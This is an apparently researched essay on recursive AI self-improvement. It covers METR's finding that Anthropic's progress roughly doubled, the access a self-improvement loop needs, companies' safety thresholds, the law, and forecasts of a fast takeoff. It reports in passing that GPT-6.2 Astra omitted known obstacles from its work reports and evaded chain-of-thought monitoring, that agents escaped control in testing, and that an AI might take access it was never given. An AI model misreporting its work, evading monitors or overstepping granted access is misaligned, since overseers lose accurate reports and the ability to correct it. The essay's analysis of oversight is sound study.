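Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double software progress through labour alone. If research compute rises by the same factor as their productivity, doubling both is enough. Labour then contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute contributes 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Applying the same split to that 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still due to other causes.

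This also brings Cotra's and Kwa's figures much closer together. If software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast and compute has kept up with the researchers, they need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. That is about what Kwa estimated from the code. The agreement may be a coincidence, because nobody has published how much Anthropic's research compute has grown, which is the figure needed to confirm it.

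Tadepalli infers that growth from what the company would have wanted to do. The inference works best if Anthropic can get more chips for research at a constant cost. In practice, it has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost of each additional chip doubled whenever the company doubled its research compute, then under the same formula, doubling its researchers' productivity would lead it to raise research compute by only about 28%. AI's part of the joint gain would rise from 55% to 78%, and its share of the whole acceleration would be about 62%.

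Total spending figures don't show whether growth in compute explains an acceleration. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and other infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But that includes the cost of serving customers. Growth in compute was also already helping to sustain the old pace, so research compute could explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster than it used to. METR ruled out such faster growth for training compute, but not for research compute. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate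 compute, which could show whether Tadepalli is right.

How much credit AI deserves also depends on whether its indirect effects count. If Anthropic moved chips into research because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI indirectly caused the growth in compute too, and 80% could be a fair description of its influence. But a test for self-sustaining acceleration has to leave out the contribution of the extra chips, so Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one for that test. Tadepalli also concludes that if research compute matters this much, governments could slow the acceleration by restricting that compute.

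### Has the loop started to compound?

Tom Davidson, who helped build several of the growth models of an intelligence explosion, explained how METR's findings changed his views in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He moved strongly towards the view that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately towards the view that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

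The second conclusion depends on each stage of the loop. Davidson thinks the evidence is strongest for the first stage, in which more capable AI provides more research labour, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large rise in labour. In the second stage, more labour must produce more research even when compute does not keep up. Davidson sees the doubling of progress so far as evidence against the most pessimistic economists, who expected a lack of compute to cancel most of the benefit, but a shortage could still become serious later. The evidence for the last stage, in which research makes AI more capable, is only slightly better than before. Some of the recent progress may have come from a period when improvements, such as those in reinforcement learning, were unusually easy to find.

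Davidson's argument about the second stage assumes that compute growth has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose along with labour, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone, and even the pessimistic view remains possible. Anthropic could publish the figure that Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. It is also unclear how strong the feedback loop is. By Cotra's square-root rule, a tenfold increase in labour is equivalent to about a threefold increase in research effort. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this would be a gain of about 7% per point, roughly half of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration under Cunningham and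 colleagues' central estimate. The gain per point may have been larger in recent months, but Anthropic's staff now use internal models that are probably several points beyond Opus 4.8, which would lower the average.

After doubling, the pace of progress could fall back, hold steady or keep rising. Suppose again that the index rose by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If AI's help stopped growing today, progress would slow towards 10 points a year as the easier ideas ran out. If the help grew just enough to offset this, progress would stay at 19. It would reach 25 and then 40 only if each gain in ability sped up research by more than the growing difficulty slowed it. METR's data cover about one year of faster progress, and its estimate of the speedup is too uncertain to show whether the pace rose further during that year.

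Claude contributed to this acceleration by writing code and running experiments for people who decided what to train, not by rewriting itself as Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI would. The company then spent months and a great deal of compute making the next model. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration is still evidence for the kind of feedback that Good had in mind. But the speed of that feedback depends on a whole company, including its chips and managers, and letting Claude edit more of its own code would not necessarily increase it.

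## What access does deployment give, and who decides whether the loop runs?

Claude speeds up research at Anthropic because Anthropic lets it write training code, run experiments and use the company's chips. Paying customers get answers and finished work from Claude but can't change the model. Both arrangements are deployment, so a forecast about "deployed" AI is of little use unless it specifies which one it covers.

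### What a full loop needs

When a customer asks a language model a question, the company's computers run the question through the model's weights and send back an answer without changing the weights. The model can use what the customer said earlier only because the scaffold feeds the earlier text back in. If the model answered with a perfect plan for improving itself, the customer would see the plan as text on a screen, but the model would be no better.

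To turn that plan into a better model, which can then make the next plan, a loop needs six things:

- the weights, if training is to build on the existing model and not start afresh
- the training code
- data, including practice tasks
- enough compute for experiments and a training run
- a test that shows whether the result is better
- the right to install the result in place of the version in use.

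People use a model in three main ways. Customers send requests to the developer's computers, the developer's staff use the model at work, or anyone can download it if the developer has published the weights. The table shows what access each arrangement normally gives.

| What the loop needs | Served to customers | Used inside the company | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, if the company allows it | Yes |
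| Training code | No | Yes | Sometimes, often only in part |
| Data | The customer's own | The company's | Rarely the original data |
| Compute | What the customer can pay for | The company's | What the user owns or rents |
| A test of success | The customer's own | The company's | Public benchmarks or the user's own |
| Right to install the result | Only in the customer's scaffold | Yes, if the company allows it | Yes, on the user's machines |

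A customer therefore has most of what an agent needs to rewrite its scaffold, but little of what it needs to change its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked within these limits, as did the six leading models that Tan and colleagues tested, whose gains soon shrank. Some companies also let customers train a private copy of a model on their own examples, but this doesn't change the model everyone else uses.

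A served model can also help to build a different one. A customer with enough chips could have it write the training code for a new network, which could later take over that job. The customer would supply everything in the table, and the served model would supply only labour. Developers try to limit what outsiders can gain from their models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

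Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and users need no further permission to change their own copies. Cost is what usually stops them. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 cost more than 200,000 times as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week run. A government or a large company could download the weights and pay for the rest, so publication is most useful to those who already have the chips.

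### Internal use can be enough

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that was not available to the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic staff were already using the most capable models extensively for research and engineering.

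AI companies and members of the public also differ in how much compute they use to run models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the companies use something like 10,000 times as much. His figure is offhand, but even if the true ratio were 100, a company could get far more research out of a model than an outsider could with the same model.

An AI working inside the company doesn't automatically get all six items. Anthropic (2026) still lists security plans from October 2024 under which employees would get access to the weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and researchers would use tools that never expose the weights directly. An AI agent can contribute a great deal under the same restrictions, because it can edit the training code, have the edit accepted by a person or an automatic check, and leave the company's systems to run the training.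 People still decide which runs to pay for and which model to install. An AI might also take access that nobody had given it, in which case the company's rules would limit it only to the extent that its security could enforce them.

Public release helps the loop indirectly, because customers' payments buy chips. A company that used half its chips to serve customers could double its research compute by turning those customers away, but it would lose their payments. With enough cash, it could go without that income for several months. A fast takeoff that relied mainly on better software could therefore happen before the public had seen any of the models involved. A takeoff that needed years of new chips would probably also need paying customers.

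If deployment means release to customers, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the loop to run. If it means internal use with all six items in place, the definition already includes the access, and the claim about a fast takeoff applies to far fewer systems.

### Why companies want the loop

The leading companies have said they intend to automate their research. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ord says the companies both hope for and fear the radical acceleration that could follow.

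Competition discourages companies from holding back. Suppose that two companies are six months apart and the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months of progress to eighteen. Ord expects such widening gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Any company that believes this has a strong reason to start the loop before its rivals do.

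Investors also reward acceleration. A company that spends billions on compute has to persuade them that its models will keep getting better. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), a slide for the sale showed the efficiency of its early-stage training curving upwards on an axis without numbers.

These pressures can hold even when a company's leaders would prefer to go slower. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. The first concern he named was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's staff were at Anthropic at the time, collecting the data that showed the pace had doubled. Leaders can consistently want everybody to slow down while refusing to go first, but as a result no company slows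 down.

Companies also have selfish reasons for caution. Ord warns that self-improvement could give a single AI with bad goals the chance to corrupt all its successors. That would endanger everyone, and the developer would also lose its most valuable product. This risk gives companies a much stronger reason to supervise the loop than to avoid running it.

### What a limit would do

A government, an industry or a single company could set limits. The limits Ord lists include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a cap on monthly AI improvement, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on some methods.

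If people must approve each new model, their review time limits how quickly one generation can follow another. If AI needs 30 days to build a model and people then need ten days to review it, each generation takes 40 days. If AI cuts the building time to three days, a generation takes 13 days, ten of which are review. However fast the AI becomes, the company cannot complete more than one generation every ten days. But faster building also makes it more tempting to skip the review, because doing so would now make the loop more than four times as fast, compared with only a third faster at the start.

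Approval also depends on what the reviewers can see. Mowshowitz reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, developers carefully analyse whether the AI could have manipulated the evidence.

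A monthly cap on capability gains would limit the result of self-improvement instead of the process. Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a cap of two points a month would allow a yearly rise equivalent to about 40 times as much compute. The cap would hold no matter how strongly the gains compounded. It would need a trustworthy measure of capability, which is hard to get from saturated benchmarks. A company near its cap would also have little reason to test thoroughly for everything its newest model could do.

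Pausing at a certain level of ability gives people time to test a model and improve its safeguards before it helps build another. The faster the loop runs, the more progress a company gives up by pausing. If the rate of progress has doubled, a six-month pause gives up a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A pause that binds every competitor avoids most of this loss, but somebody has to check that they have all stopped, and algorithm research inside a company is harder to see from outside than a new product.

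Ord suggests that governments could require reporting of generation times. This wouldn't slow anything by itself, but a regulator who saw rounds shrink from six months to three and then to six weeks would know that little time was left to agree on stronger measures.

### What Anthropic's threshold triggers

Anthropic has a threshold for "automated R&D" (research and development), which a model or a trend can meet in two ways. The first is that Claude could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. That rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. For this second way, it must also be plausible that automation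 accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

At twice the rate, one year brings as much progress as two used to. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is worth a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and the threshold requires roughly that much in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would usually not be enough to reach it.

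In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the definition further. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI's help keeps it steady. AI has doubled the pace in one sense, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect acceleration. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

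The threshold has also been difficult to apply. In METR's view, the models of 15 July may already have crossed it. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

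That statement came almost four months after the July models. At a doubled pace, that is enough time for almost eight months of ordinary progress. The delay did no evident harm, but it shows how much discretion a company has when it measures its own speed with data that few outsiders can see.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company commits itself to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety plans. The plans for this threshold include:

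- ambitious research projects on protecting the weights from the best-equipped attackers
- complete logs of all critical work on AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and of the safeguards against misuse
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments. The logs would help most to keep people in control of the loop, because they would cover each new model's training as well as its release.

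In an earlier version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic reaffirmed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped the unilateral part of that commitment when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

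Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

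Neither commitment covers the situation the rewrite was meant for, where several companies are close together and some have weak protections. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and in April it made clear that it remains free to do so. That freedom is worth something, but every company already had it. The argument for the rewrite is reasonable for a company whose rivals would take its place if it paused. But every rival can use the same excuse, and each can wait for evidence about the others that may never be clear enough.

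The commitments to delay apply to a particular model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But a rate of progress can meet the threshold, as it did in November, and a statement about expected progress does not identify a model. The wording therefore leaves Anthropic's leaders to decide which model, present or future, the commitments cover.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

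The policy does cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed. These intervals are short at today's pace, but if each new generation of models took one month, up to six could pass between regular reports, and the next model could be ready by the time the 30-day analysis appeared.

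Outside reviewers can disagree in public but cannot stop a training run. Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted this conclusion because of other evidence about the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR found such a speedup at Anthropic later that year.

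### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI also has a threshold for self-improvement. On 17 November, a week after Anthropic's amended filing, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety assessment of two new models. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and called it the first model to do so that it was "deploying externally". That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High before. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold.

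Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the High capability level if it helped each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI was to protect such a model with strong security controls. A model reached the next level, Critical, if it could fully automate AI research, which it could show by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

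EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched both models on the day it published the card, so the High rating did not keep GPT-6.2 Astra from customers. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened internal security against human misuse and unauthorized behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating but doubts that the precautions would be enough when they were most needed.

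Both models also reached Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them with those safeguards. In practice, the highest rating in that category required protections but did not prevent release. OpenAI might treat a Critical rating for self-improvement more strictly, because restrictions on customers would not reduce the danger from its own use of the model. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a model had reached that level and whether its safeguards were adequate.

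### What the law reaches

Many AI rules apply when a company sells or releases a product, which is too late if the loop runs on unreleased models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an exception. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

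SB 53 requires companies to publish their precautions and follow them. It does not limit how fast a model may improve or require anyone's approval before one generation trains the next. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute and other infrastructure in 15 minutes.

Stronger measures were only proposals in late 2026. Way Into AI reports that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on self-improving AI. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but reported only 27 cases publicly. If the allegation is true, companies could easily evade a cap that relied on their own reports.

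Lawmakers could get better information without a new law. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Elected officials could then see the evidence the company redacted from METR's assessment, while the technical details stayed hidden from competitors.

A group of California nonprofits has instead sued seven legal entities from five groups of AI developers, according to EconoTimes. The nonprofits are asking the court to ban these companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into them. The first ban would stop the loop at those companies, if the court granted it. The second ban alone would not affect most of the present acceleration, because people at Anthropic still direct the research that Claude speeds up.

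## How likely is a fast takeoff once self-modification and deployment are given?

Even if nobody stops an AI from repeatedly modifying itself, a fast takeoff also requires that its changes improve it, that the gains compound, and that the whole rise in capability take no more than about a year. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each condition separately and then combine the estimates into a single probability.

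### A chain of five steps

The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to multiply them. If an AI has an 80% chance of getting the access it needs, and its gains then have a 50% chance of compounding, the chance of both is 40%. The table multiplies the probabilities of five steps, starting from an AI that can modify itself and is in use. Access includes compute, and a shortage of compute is also one reason gains might not compound. All the figures are illustrative.

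| Step | Chance if all earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's changes keep making it better | 0.9 | 90% |
| It has access to the weights, training code, data and compute | 0.8 | 72% |
| Developers set it to work on AI and let the loop run | 0.8 | 58% |
| Its gains compound | 0.5 | 29% |
| They carry AI from human level to far beyond it within about a year | 0.5 | 14% |

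The chance that all five steps happen is only about one in seven, even though none of them is unlikely on its own. For the combined probability to reach 95%, each step would have to be about 99% likely. Someone who accepted Davidson and Houlden's 58% chance that the returns to research are high enough for acceleration, and was certain of the other four steps, would still put the probability of a fast takeoff by this route at 58%.

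The doubtful steps also affect the total most. If the forecaster became certain that the AI's changes would help, the total would rise only from 14% to 16%. Becoming certain that the gains compound would raise it to 29%.

### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying gives the wrong answer if the forecaster estimates each step by itself. Suppose that useful improvements to AI software are either plentiful or scarce, and that each possibility is 50% likely. If they are plentiful, there is a 90% chance that gains compound and a 90% chance that the rise then takes less than a year. If they are scarce, both chances are 10%. Each step averages 50% across the two cases, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the actual chance of both steps is

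½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

If gains compound, improvements are probably plentiful, so the rise will probably be quick too. Assigning 41% to the last two steps together raises the probability of the whole chain from 14% to 24%.

Dependence can also lower the total. Developers who saw their AI improving that quickly might take fright and stop it, or a government might step in. The forecaster can multiply the steps in any order, so permission can go last. If people would let such a rapid loop continue only half the time, the total is

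0.9 × 0.8 × 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15

which is almost back to the original figure.

Forecasters' estimates can also change when they are asked to assume a condition. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

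When the forecasters supposed that AI beat people at day-long research tasks, their answers hardly changed, because many already expected that to happen. But when they supposed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among them thought a tripling of the pace more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With only 18 forecasters, the exact medians mean little, but the pattern makes sense, because people learn little from a condition they already expected. AI agents have been editing their own scaffolds since at least 2025, so news that another can do so should barely change anybody's forecast.

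### Other routes to the same end

The five-step chain leaves out some ways in which a fast takeoff could happen. One is a burst of progress that begins when AI takes over the research and then fades. Suppose that such a burst has a 20% chance of producing a fast takeoff if gains do not compound. It requires the same first three steps, so it adds

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06

The two routes cannot overlap because gains compound in only one of them. Their probabilities add up to about 20%, compared with 14% for the original chain alone.

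Several companies could also run the loop. If three companies each had an 80% chance of letting it run and decided independently, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 99%. But a new law or a frightening accident would probably affect all three, so the true figure is lower. If it is 90%, the original chain gives 16%. A discovery by human researchers could also set off a takeoff, and this counts towards the probability in the original claim because that claim doesn't specify a cause.

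### Why long chains give low answers

Almost any event looks improbable if someone breaks it into enough steps, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

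People make this mistake partly because they feel uncomfortable writing down 97% or 99%, even when a step is that likely. They also forget that an event that has passed the early stages is more likely to pass the later ones. Suppose a forecaster splits permission into four parts: the company's leaders want the loop, the board agrees, investors pay for it, and no government forbids it. If permission has an 80% chance, the parts must average about 95% each. A forecaster who cautiously writes 80% for every part ends up with 41% for permission, which lowers the total for the five-step chain from 14% to about 7% even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

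A low answer may still be right despite the fallacy, because breaking an event into steps can expose a difficulty that an overall guess would miss. People also make the opposite mistake. They may find a detailed story about an AI takeoff more convincing than the separate events in it, although the story can't be more probable than any one of them. A sensible check is to also guess the overall probability directly, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

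Recent forecasts of AI progress give some reason to worry more about guessing too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years before the median expert expected, though luck may have played a part because that took only five correct answers out of 15. But underestimating scores on a programming test doesn't necessarily mean underestimating the chance of a takeoff, which depends on much more than programming.

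### What counts as self-modification?

The answer also depends on what counts as "self-modification". Researchers already run dozens of loops that qualify in the broad sense, and no fast takeoff has followed. If each loop independently had a 95% chance of soon causing one, the chance that just ten of them would all fail would be about one in ten trillion.

Defenders of the claim can reply that they meant a much more capable AI. Eth and Davidson considered one that could replace every researcher at a leading AI company. Assuming that nobody got in its way and that the company's stock of chips stayed fixed, they gave a 30–60% chance that AI progress would keep accelerating. They put this estimate in a footnote and said they were hesitant to give it, in case readers attached too much weight to the exact numbers.

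Even if the definition includes compounding, the rise could be fast or slow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered a scenario in which AI R&D is fully automated, the returns to research stay between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else holds progress back. Under these assumptions, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half, but would be slower than that for much of the first year.

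To make the claim nearly certain, its defenders have to define a self-modifying AI as one with such superhuman research skill that it can always find its next big improvement, however hard that is, and make it within weeks. Almost by definition, such an AI would improve enormously within a year. But the claim then gives no reason to expect a takeoff, because the doubt is now about whether such an AI will ever exist. With the illustrative figures, a takeoff might have a 95% chance given this kind of AI, but the AI has only a 15% chance of arising, so the combined chance is still about 14%.

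### What forecasters have published

Several people have published probabilities for events related to a fast takeoff. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used public information to estimate a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He argues that AI can already do much or all of the engineering, and that most progress in AI comes from patient engineering rather than brilliant ideas. He gave only a 30% chance for 2027 because AI had not yet shown the creativity he thinks the remaining progress requires. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that today's methods have a fundamental deficiency that people would have to fix.

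The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion, revised its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

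Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's members, discussed these questions with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on a podcast published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Christiano, who argued in 2018 that self-improvement would arrive gradually, has also given a figure, which Mowshowitz quotes from Patel's summary (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

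| Forecast | Event | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | AI software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips | AI can replace all AI research staff, and people don't prevent it | 30–60% |
| METR, August 2025 | Six years' worth of progress in two years, before 2029 | Nothing further | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model can train its own successor by the end of 2028 | Nothing further | 60% |
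| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year | No slowdown | about 33% |
| Erdil, in Patel, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Nothing further | about 20% |
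| Kokotajlo, in Patel, November 2026 | The same as for Erdil | No substantial slowdown | over 50% |

### Why the forecasts differ

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events. Clark's 60% is for a model that can train a successor, but the training might take months and the successor might be only slightly better. METR's forecasters considered a tripling of the pace, which is far short of a fast takeoff if it lasts only two years. They also answered more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so they might well give higher figures now.

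Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are also higher than ones that allow for it. Lifland and colleagues, who are calling for an industry-wide pause, give a range of 35–65% on the assumption that no slowdown happens. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevented the event, that range would fall to about 25–46%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what AI could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil is considering a loop that would continue through many orders of magnitude before fading, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, and put it at 10–20% for the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel.

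Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Both steps must be quite likely for their combined chance to exceed 50%. If they are equally likely, each needs a chance of at least 71%, so Kokotajlo must be counting on a good chance of automation in 2028 if it doesn't come in 2027.

Forecasters also differ in how far they extend recent trends. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Lifland and colleagues project a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 when they extend Anthropic's automation figures, and in mid-2028 when they extend staff reports of how much AI helps them. Neither method accounts for automation speeding up the trend or for the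 last tasks being harder to automate.

The most detailed model from Lifland and colleagues gives an earlier date for a superhuman AI researcher, with a median of February 2027, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. They calculated from METR's report that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, then kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup this large by November 2026 a chance of under 4%. The forecast therefore comes from a small fraction of the simulations, and the team acknowledges that the surprise could mean the model is wrong. If Tadepalli is right that more research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's part of the speedup is at most about 1.4, and far more of the original simulations would match.

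Such large revisions show how sensitive the forecasts are to a few months of evidence. According to Way Into AI, the *AI 2027* forecast for AI that beats top experts moved later during 2025, then earlier again, to between September 2027 and September 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it plausible in 2027.

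Forecasters' views may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Company staff see models that outsiders cannot, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies, and they may profit if others believe in it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and earlier participants had recommended some of them, so the sample may not represent either group well.

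The forecasts are also less independent than they appear from a list of names. Clark, Eth and Davidson all co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, use a simple model by Davidson as one of their methods. METR's report on Anthropic influenced several of the November forecasts, so a mistake in it could skew those forecasts in the same direction.

Companies often describe the future without giving probabilities. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, summarizes three scenarios that Anthropic set out that month. Anthropic judged it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research on new models. This ranking doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought a fast takeoff was, because the most likely of three scenarios could have a probability of only 34%, and people could also stay in control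 during a fast takeoff.

### Why none of these is the claim's probability

The original claim assumes that an AI can modify itself and that people deploy it. None of the forecasters in the table assumed exactly this. Eth and Davidson assumed much more, since their AI could already do all the research. Most of the others estimated the chance of an event by a certain date, which depends on both when capable AI arrives and what it does then. Someone who expects the necessary AI in 2040 could give a fast takeoff only a 5% chance before 2029 and still think it almost certain once that AI exists.

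The dated forecasts also describe a different event from a fast takeoff. AI might beat every expert before 2028 after several years of steady improvement, without going from human level to far beyond it in a single year. A fast takeoff could also begin in 2035, too late to count in any of the dated forecasts.

Multiplying two forecasts gives a rough estimate of 18–36%. Clark puts the chance of AI that can build its own successor at 60%, and Eth and Davidson put the chance of acceleration once AI can do all the research at 30–60%. But the two conditions don't quite match, because a model might be able to train a successor without being able to replace every researcher. Eth and Davidson also assumed that people would not interfere.

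Some of the accelerations in that 18–36% would also be too slow for a fast takeoff. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first training run takes two months and each later run takes less time than the one before. If each takes 75% as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into eight months, which is quick enough. If each takes 90% as long, the runs could take up to 20 months in total, and AI might still be far from superhuman after the first year.
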